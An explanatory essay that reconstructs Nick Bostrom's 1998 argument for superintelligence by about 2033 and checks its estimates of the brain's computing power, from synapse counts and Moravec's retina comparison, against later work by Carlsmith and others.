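# Nick Bostrom's 1998 Case for Superintelligence by 2033

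## What did Bostrom argue in 1998?

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is a paper by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom about when machines might become much more intelligent than people. Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, outlined a case for expecting "superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033. He estimated how much computing a human brain does and projected when computer hardware would match it. He then argued that brain research could supply the software by about 2012, and that machines with human abilities would soon lead to machines with far greater ones.

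Others had reasoned this way before Bostrom. The mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he too relied largely on the steady progress of hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had been estimating the brain's computing power since the 1970s, and Bostrom took one of his own two brain estimates from Moravec.

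### What counts as a superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but negotiated badly would not meet this definition.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a group of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he says they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Without this exclusion, someone could argue that superintelligence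 has existed for as long as large organisations have, which would leave no arrival date to forecast.

Bostrom also uses the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster than a human brain. In *FAQ* (August 1998), a text for newcomers that he posted to a mailing list, he contrasted it with a strong kind that is better in quality as well as speed, and remarked that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Vinge had drawn the same distinction five years earlier, also using a dog as the example. But Bostrom added that the distinction might not be sharp, and an earlier post of his, *Genius dogs* (October 1997), gives a reason. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by hand, so a sufficiently accelerated human who already had the right program could follow it to do whatever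 a superintelligence does. In the same post, Bostrom worked out, half in jest, how twenty poodles might manage it too.

### How the paper came about

In the same October 1997 post, Bostrom announced that he was writing a paper on why superintelligence might arrive "within 30 or 40 years or sooner", even without nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things molecule by molecule. He had some relevant training. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a master's thesis in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain as a computing system, before his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000.

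Bostrom's draft (1997), version 1.1, dated 10 December, already contains the brain estimates and all the hardware dates of the later text. It lacks the later sentences on companies, the scientific community and consciousness, and it covers the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence in two short paragraphs. Bostrom expanded these to four when he revised the paper on 25 October 1998. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* that year, and *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted it in 2006.

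Bostrom added postscripts to the online version in October 1998, August 2000, October 2005 and March 2008. The first three mostly check new supercomputers against the forecast. In the last, he explains that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he would give it less than a 50% chance.

The paper came out of a small circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human capacities. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they did so partly to make transhumanist ideas academically respectable, after years of mailing-list discussion of very mixed quality. The first issue of the movement's journal included Moravec's paper on the same question, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

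### Brains, computers and networks

Bostrom's argument relies on a few basic ideas from biology and computing. According to the Dana Foundation (2023), when a neuron, the brain's signalling cell, is stimulated, it takes in positively charged ions and fires once its voltage reaches about −55 millivolts. An electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, then travels down the cell's output fibre to a synapse, a tiny gap between two neurons. The signal becomes chemical there, as molecules cross the gap and attach to receptors on the next cell. For his upper estimate, Bostrom mostly counts activity at the synapses.

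Bostrom measures computer speed in operations per second, or ops, where one operation is a basic step such as adding two numbers. He writes large numbers as powers of ten, in which the exponent gives the number of zeros, so 10^12 is a trillion and 10^17 is a thousand times 10^14. A machine that does a trillion operations per second runs at one "teraops", or Tops. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 Tops. A figure in ops for the brain is a claim about how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work, since neurons do not literally do arithmetic.

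Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People have since used the name for several different trends. For his argument, Bostrom used it to mean exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, after inflation. He allowed for a doubling time of either 12 or 18 months. Computing power grows about a thousandfold in ten years at the faster rate and in fifteen years at the slower one, so most of his hardware dates come in pairs.

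An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain and made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from others, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. The network's abilities lie in these weights, which it acquires through training rather than from a programmer entering them by hand. During training, a learning rule repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples or experience. Running the network afterwards means feeding it new input and using the weights it already has.

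Training a program and running it can make very different demands on a computer. Moravec wrote in 1998 that developers had spent months or years training the speech-recognition programs of the day, yet each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would do the learning once for a whole production line. Bostrom's brain figures describe how fast a machine must run to keep up with a brain, and give no total for the computing needed to train it. For example, a machine that runs at 10^14 operations per second for one year performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in all. Bostrom mostly pictured a machine that learns from experience, as a child does, and on that picture hardware fast enough to run the mind is also fast enough to train it, given time.

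### The argument, link by link

With these terms in hand, the whole case fits into six steps.

1. The human brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure is Moravec's, from a comparison of the retina with robot vision; Bostrom got the upper one by counting synapses and signals.
2. The fastest supercomputers will reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The earlier year in each pair assumes a doubling every 12 months, the later year a doubling every 18.
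3. Leading AI laboratories will have machines of this power within ten years after that. The wait will be shorter if funding agencies come to appreciate what such machines could do.
4. Brain science will have worked out the principles by which the brain learns by about 2012. Programmers can then give a network similar learning rules and a suitable starting structure, connect it to cameras and microphones, and let it learn from experience.
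5. Once there is human-level AI, superintelligence will soon follow. AI systems will help to build better ones, faster chips will speed up the minds that already exist, and one machine can copy a skill from another without repeating the training.
6. People will want to build it. Every improvement along the way pays, there are military motives as well, and Bostrom sees no natural stopping point. If nobody can guarantee that such machines will be harmless, he expects that people will probably build them anyway.

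Some steps in the argument are firmer than others, and Bostrom presented them that way. He calculated the hardware dates but called the fifteen years for brain science "a wild guess". The conclusion does not depend entirely on that guess, because he describes imitating the brain as one of several ways to get the software. If neuroscience came late but another method worked, the conclusion would still hold.

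Moravec's paper casts some doubt on the third step. The figure of 10^14 was his own, and he thought supercomputers would pass it within a decade. But he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive people were available. He thought AI research would have to wait until a machine of that power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He and Bostrom used the same estimate of the brain's computing power and had much the same view of Moore's law, but their dates differ by as much as twenty years because they disagreed about how much money somebody would spend on the experiment.

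Bostrom also had to explain why earlier promises about AI had failed. He blamed hardware for the field's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers then worked with computers of about 10^6 ops, a hundred million times too slow even by his lower estimate for the brain, so he argued that they could not have succeeded however good their ideas were. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, disagreed with that diagnosis. His student Moravec recalls him saying that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If slow hardware was the main obstacle, the date depends mostly on the first three steps of Bostrom's argument, and a projection of computing power is a reasonable guide to it. If the field lacked ideas, the date depends on progress in software, which Bostrom could only guess at.

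### Where the date comes from

Bostrom estimates when the necessary hardware and brain science will be available. At the start of the paper, he says superintelligence will arrive within "the first third of the next century", but none of his calculations produce that date, and his conclusion gives no date for superintelligence.

One can reconstruct a calculation that comes close to the 2033 date. In the slowest case at each step, supercomputers reach 10^17 ops in 2024 and AI laboratories get comparable machines up to ten years later, in 2034, long after the brain science is ready. A century that begins in January 2001 completes its first third in the spring of 2034, so the fit is good, perhaps suspiciously good. In the fastest case, supercomputers reach 10^14 ops in 2004, the laboratories catch up by 2014 at the latest, and the learning principles are available from 2012, which would put human-level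 AI in the early 2010s.

The slow version of the calculation leaves no time for the fifth step before 2033. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2034 and improves only because its hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. Three doublings would make it eight times as fast, but they would take until 2038 or 2039. Finishing by 2033 would require either an earlier step to go better than the worst case or AI systems to improve one another within months. The hardware date of 2024 is also doubtful, because it extends Moore's law twelve years past about 2012, the point after which Bostrom wrote that the law probably had little predictive power. He said he knew of no direct reason why the law should fail by then, but that is weaker than a reason to expect it to hold.

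Bostrom may also have settled on a rough date before he made the calculations. When he announced the paper in October 1997, he already had a horizon of 30 or 40 years in mind, which gives a range of 2027 to 2037 and includes 2033. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay he first drafted that April and later revised, he put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%, again without a derivation. If so, the paper's calculations support an expectation he already held, and the exact year is less well supported than his estimates of brains and computers.

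## How much computing does the brain do, counted by its synapses?

Bostrom got his upper figure for the brain, 10^17 operations per second, by multiplying four numbers. He assumed that the brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 5 × 10^3 synapses each, which makes 5 × 10^14 synapses. He also assumed that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second on average and that each signal carries about 5 bits, a bit being the information in one choice between two alternatives. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. The rounding hardly matters for his purposes, because computers that double in speed every 12 to 18 months become 2.5 times faster in two years or less.

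### Why Bostrom took it for a ceiling

Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than this estimate and might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the brain's background noise, so counting every signal may mean counting the same message many times. A computer has far less noise, so it might need to send the message only once.

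Bostrom also expected simulated neurons to be much simpler than real ones. Neuroscientists can use any amount of computing to simulate a single neuron's chemistry and electrical behaviour in detail, but someone building an AI needs only the features of the neuron's response that affect what the whole network can do. Bostrom admitted that nobody knew which features those were, though he thought simple, standardised units would probably be enough.

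Bostrom thought programmers could eventually replace groups of a thousand neurons with modules that need less computing. That might bring the total down to the 10^14 that Moravec had estimated from the retina. But he noted that if nobody can design such modules without first building a whole artificial brain, this reduction would come only after human-level AI exists.

In a footnote, Bostrom considered reasons the figure might be too low. The most serious was timing, because whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive. A rate of 100 signals a second corresponds to time steps of 10 milliseconds. He thought 1-millisecond steps would be fine enough for almost everything except a few special tasks, such as locating sounds. In an unoptimised simulation, these shorter steps would require ten times as much computing. He kept his figure because he suspected that the other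 numbers in his calculation were too high, and because a tenfold increase would delay the hardware by only three to five years.

### Bits and operations

Multiplying signals per second by bits per signal gives bits per second, but Bostrom gave his answer in ops and compared it with the speed of supercomputers. Supercomputer makers measure speed by counting additions and multiplications, typically of 64-bit numbers. A bit of information doesn't correspond to a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so the comparison needs a further assumption, which Bostrom did not state.

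*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) reviews many estimates of this kind, which make different assumptions. In one, published in 1996, Robert Freitas estimated 10^14 bits per second for the brain, then divided by the 64 bits in each number a supercomputer processes to get roughly a trillion operations per second. The same division would turn Bostrom's 2.5 × 10^17 into about 4 × 10^15 operations per second.

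In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats the bits differently. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate this with one addition. The number of bits determines how precise that addition has to be, but doesn't increase the number of additions. One study he cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in a synapse's strength, close to Bostrom's 5, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be good enough. On this view, Bostrom's inputs give 5 × 10^16 low-precision operations. The answer can therefore vary about sixtyfold even among people who agree completely about the brain.

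### How often neurons fire

Bostrom's firing rate of 100 spikes per second causes a bigger error. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but it is far above the average a human being could sustain, because each spike uses energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who worked out how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Even an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

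Researchers may have overestimated firing rates because their electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and says 100 is too high. A more recent paper on brain-like chips, *More than MACs* (2025), uses 0.7 spikes per second, with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

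With 86 billion neurons, 0.7 signals a second and his other two numbers unchanged, Bostrom's formula gives about 1.5 × 10^15, some 170 times less than he calculated. His counts of neurons and synapses have held up well, and nearly all of the drop comes from the firing rate. This also weakens his explanation for the thousandfold gap between his two brain estimates, 10^17 and Moravec's 10^14. He attributed the gap to redundancy, but a realistic firing rate removes most of it without assuming any redundancy.

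Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, made a similar count in the online exchange *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He divided the 30 billion neurons of the cortex into columns of about 100 cells, each acting as a single unit, which gave him roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between them. Sandberg too assumed 100 spikes a second, so these links carry 10^16 events a second, and he allowed one computer instruction for each. At one spike a second, his method gives 10^14 instructions a second, the same as Moravec's figure.

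| Estimate | Synapses or links | Signals per second on each | Multiplier per signal | Product per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Bostrom's formula, newer inputs | 4.3 × 10^14 | 0.7 | 5 bits | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^14 | 100 | 1 instruction | 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 FLOP | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^15 | 1 | 100 FLOP | 10^17 |

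### How much work each signal takes

Carlsmith estimates that between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses every second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each. One FLOP covers the single addition described above, while the higher figures allow for details that an addition misses, such as the rise and fade of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had allowed 40 FLOP. Carlsmith thinks the same range would probably cover learning, the gradual change in the strength of synapses. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

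A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith's estimates of the computing this requires range from 10^13 FLOP/s, using the simple units of artificial neural networks, to 10^17 FLOP/s, using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model of how ions flow through a neuron's membrane. He suspects the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are more detailed than necessary.

The top of Carlsmith's range is the figure Bostrom published in 1998, but the two reached it differently. Bostrom assumed at least a hundred times too many signals and allowed very few operations for each. These errors roughly cancel if imitating a signal takes about 100 operations, but if one operation is enough, his ceiling is at least a hundred times too high.

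After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He added that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus on the matter.

That verdict is about how much computing would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting the old bridge's bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not that 50,000 would be too few. Bostrom's ceiling is the same kind of estimate, so a cleverly designed machine might need much less computing.

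Counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the method to the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. One operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14, or 200,000 times less. In 1998, Moravec had made much the same objection to Sandberg's count. He did not think it useful to count the switching of neurons, because a system's design greatly affects how much finished computation it produces.

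### The case for much higher figures

Some researchers think the synapse count leaves out most of the brain's computing. A neuron receives its inputs along dendrites, branching fibres that can produce their own electrical spikes, and it may do a good deal of processing there before it fires.

Carlsmith's report cites a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict how a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

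That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system itself performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but could not be used as one.

The shape of dendrites gives another reason for caution. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one further operation to the sum, which takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Now give it ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own operation before passing on the result. The neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120. Carlsmith credits this argument to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. The argument has a gap, because synapses need computation only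 when a spike arrives, whereas branches might need it every millisecond. In that case, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise the total computation by a similar factor.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in a 2015 blog post that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, which he regarded as an underestimate. He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. His calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of dendritic branches, and then by several recent time steps for each. This counts a separate operation for every possible pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are not on any given branch. If signals combine step by step as they travel along the dendrite, the operation counts mostly add instead of multiplying, and the estimate falls by several orders of magnitude.

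Estimates are also higher when the aim is to copy the brain's biology. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, including three that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings as well as its abilities. They estimated 10^18 FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour inside each cell, and 10^25 if the cell's metabolism is included too. Carlsmith's 10^15 is compatible with these figures because it is an estimate for matching human abilities by any method.

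### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question "has no canonical answer". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher figure for the whole brain, between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPS, again because of the firing rate it uses. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and then by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the maximum possible given the pause a neuron needs after each spike. An average of 0.7 firings a second would give 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 FLOPS.

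Most such estimates multiply synapses by firing rates and differ mainly in the numbers they use, as Carlsmith notes of the older ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in the basic approach would make them all wrong.

### What Blue Brain was supposed to settle

A working simulation would be better evidence than any estimate based on synapse counts, and in 2005 Bostrom thought one might be coming. That May, the Swiss university EPFL and IBM had launched the Blue Brain project to build an accurate software replica of a neocortical column, a small block of cortex with about 10,000 neurons, within two or three years. They hoped to simulate an entire brain later. In his postscript that October, Bostrom wrote that success would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence.

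He put that bound at about 2 × 10^19 ops, which appears to be a mistake. The column was to run in real time on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10^9 for each neuron. For the 10^11 neurons that Bostrom assumed in 1998, the total is 2.3 × 10^20, ten times his figure. His figure fits a brain of about 10 billion neurons, roughly the number in the human neocortex alone. Scaling by synapses also gives a much higher figure than his, because the plan called for 10^7 to 10^8 synapses in the column, and a brain with 5 × 10^14 of them would need about 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second.

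Blue Brain never produced the evidence Bostrom was hoping for. Its best-known result, published in 2015 by its founder Henry Markram and colleagues, was a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A simulation can set an upper bound on the computing needed for intelligence only if it does something intelligent, and an isolated fragment of rat cortex has no task to perform. The project ended in December 2024 without having simulated a human brain. Markram's estimates for a whole human brain, which Carlsmith collects, ranged from 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for one that follows individual molecules.

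Other groups have since simulated networks as large as the brain, using much simpler neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a Chinese cluster of about 14,000 graphics chips. The cluster's theoretical peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOPS is slightly above Bostrom's ceiling, but the network had only about a tenth of the synapses he assumed. The simulation does not show that 10^17 FLOPS is enough for human intelligence, because a network of the brain's size does not necessarily think.

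Much smaller nervous systems have also been hard to simulate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that newer models reproduce some of the worm's behaviours. They still call the hardware requirements for emulating a brain "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

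### Speed or memory

Bostrom considered only the speed of the hardware because he argued that memory would not be a limit. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation they could perform per second. Simulating a synapse that passes on 100 signals a second takes at least 100 operations a second, and a computer that fast would have about 100 bytes of memory. The synapse probably stores only about one byte, a figure that Sandberg thought experience with neural models supported. A computer fast enough to simulate each of the brain's neurons would therefore have more than enough memory.

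Both premises have failed. At a realistic firing rate, a synapse passes on about one signal a second. If each signal takes one operation, the synapse needs about as many bytes as operations per second, which leaves no spare memory. Computer memory has also stopped growing in step with speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare two supercomputers, Japan's Earth Simulator and the American El Capitan. In 2004 the Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and ran at 41 trillion operations per second. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes and runs at 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second. Speed grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines but memory only 540-fold, so El Capitan has about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second.

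At one byte per synapse, El Capitan could store Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses ten times over. But a simulation must also move that data between memory and processors, and between chips. Over the past two decades, peak processor speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of fetching data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of exchanging it between chips 1.4-fold in the same two-year period. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing speed, are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. Programmers can reduce the problem by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, but few common simulation tools are built to do this.

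The Chinese simulation shows how far the balance has shifted. Its graphics chips can perform more than 2,600 operations a second for every synapse in the network, but they have less than five bytes of memory for each. The cluster's peak speed is above 10^17 operations a second, but its graphics chips have only 224 terabytes of memory in total. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses would need 500 terabytes, even at one byte each.

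## What does comparing the retina with robot vision add?

Bostrom took his lower figure for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, from Moravec. Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, worked out how much computing the job took, and scaled the answer up to the whole brain. Unlike counting synapses, this method doesn't require deciding how much computing each nerve signal represents. But the result depends on an accurate account of what the tissue does and on a rule for scaling from that tissue to the whole brain.

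### From the eye to the whole brain

The tissue was the retina, a paper-thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because biologists understand its structure well and its function is simple by the brain's standards. It has about 100 million neurons, of which a million, the ganglion cells, send the results down the optic nerve. Moravec took each ganglion cell to report on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge (a difference in brightness between neighbouring points) or motion (a change over time). He had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s, and he put the cost of one such detection at about 100 computer instructions. The retina seemed to process about ten images a second, so he multiplied:

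10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

He estimates that the human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, for the whole brain.

Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. As Carlsmith points out, Moravec acknowledged in 1988 that people can still notice a flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would raise the estimate fivefold, but that is small compared with the uncertainty in the step from retina to brain. For that step, Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain works like the part he understood. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that most of the brain remained mysterious, but that all its neurons seemed to do about as much work as those in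 the visual system. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### The chess check

Moravec tested his figure of 100 million MIPS against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips to process moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case his close match with Deep Blue supported the retina estimate. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, added that hardly anyone else could reach that efficiency.

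This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own estimate for the brain, and then judged the answer reasonable. With Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17, the efficiency would be about 1/30,000, which could be reasonable too. Moravec's paper includes a case of far lower efficiency. He put human ability at general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second. If a brain worth 10^14 operations per second calculates that slowly, its efficiency at chess could be almost anything.

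The check doesn't rule out low estimates of the brain's power either. A brain that performed 10^12 operations per second would have only a third of Deep Blue's power, so Kasparov would have needed a way of playing that took less computation than Deep Blue's. He surely had one, since no human player examines millions of positions a second.

Moravec also noticed that his estimates gave the brain about the same ratio of memory to speed as the computers of the time. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 synapses would store 100 million megabytes, which is one megabyte for each of his 100 million MIPS. But he explained that buyers kept computers near that ratio because it suited human timescales, so the match is weak evidence about how much computing neurons do.

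### Neurons or volume

Bostrom describes the last step of the calculation differently from Moravec. In his account, one multiplies the computing power of an average neuron in the tissue by the number of neurons in the brain. Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and got 10^13. *The Universal Robot* expresses the same figure as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, each doing the work of one retina. For his 1998 book, Moravec scaled by volume instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's, and the figure rose to 10^14. His estimate for the retina stayed at 10^9.

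Bostrom's version of the method gives a much lower answer with the neuron counts in Moravec's 1998 paper. In that paper, the retina has 10^8 neurons and the brain has 10^11, a ratio of 1,000, so the brain would need only 10^12 operations per second. By this estimate, the 1.5-Tops supercomputer of December 1997 already had the power of a human brain.

The 1988 figure implies a ratio of 10,000, and the difference could come from which cells one counts. The retina has about 100 million light receptors and something like 10 million other cells, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), notes of an interview with a Stanford neurobiologist who models the retina. Leaving out the receptors gives a ratio of 10,000 and brings the estimate for the brain back to 10^13.

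Elsewhere in his argument, Bostrom divided 10^14 operations per second by the brain's 10^11 neurons and concluded that 1,000 per second might be enough for each. The retina calculation gives only 10 for each of the retina's 10^8 neurons. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the switch to volume, which assumes that a larger neuron does more computation.

The retina's volume is also hard to determine. Moravec's factor of 100,000 implies 0.015 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar, who gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or 0.4 cubic centimetres in all. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method would give 4 × 10^12. Moravec and Sarpeshkar may have been measuring slightly different things, since a later version of the calculation, which Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*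 quotes, refers to 0.02 grams of "processing circuitry". But Moravec described the whole human retina as less than a centimetre square, and Sarpeshkar's figure is at least 25 times that area.

Carlsmith compared several ways of scaling up, with factors that range from 10^3 to 10^6:

| Basis for scaling | Size of brain relative to retina | Brain estimate from Moravec's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
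| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Synapses look like the best of these bases for scaling from the retina to the brain. Moravec preferred volume because a large neuron can do the work of many small ones. In his example, one neuron with ten thousand synapses matches 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. If the connections are what matter, one may as well count them. Counting synapses also avoids an objection in the Foresight Institute's post, that much of the brain is bundles of wiring and the retina is not. Moravec's 10^14 is then still within the range, at the bottom, though not for the reason he gave. The retina's synapse count is uncertain, however, because the figure of about a billion comes from Sarpeshkar, and Carlsmith was not sure where Sarpeshkar had found it.

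### The debate of March and April 1998

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical. It is highly optimised and regular in structure, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might have significantly more computing power.

Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because the two tissues differ so much in structure, and preferred to count neurons. With 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, he wrote, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec's estimate "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". But a smaller multiplier gives a smaller brain estimate, here 10^12 to 10^13, so by Sandberg's numbers Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too large, not too small.

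Moravec did not mention the slip in his reply. He agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. But he defended using volume. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get as much useful computation as possible from each unit of volume, whatever the number of cells.

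He could not tell whether relying on the retina would make his figure too high or too low. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into the average piece of brain, because vision is so important and the retina must be thin enough for light to pass through. In that case his figure would be too high. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs, and his figure would then be too low.

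Another commentator, Paul Hughes, asked about microtubules, tiny protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. He thought that if they played a vital role in the brain's computing, Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that his comparison started with the whole retina rather than with single neurons. A computer of 1,000 MIPS could detect edges and motion about as well as the retina does, so the estimate already includes whatever the retina's microtubules contribute, unless the retina produces "results no one yet suspects".

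The answer works for the retina but doesn't settle the matter for the brain, because if microtubules did little in the retina and a great deal in the cortex, Moravec's method would miss their contribution. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, replied to Hughes more directly. He saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything in the brain, and said that standard equations already describe the behaviour of neurons in a dish very well. He added that all complex cells have microtubules, so their presence wouldn't explain why our minds depend on our brains in particular.

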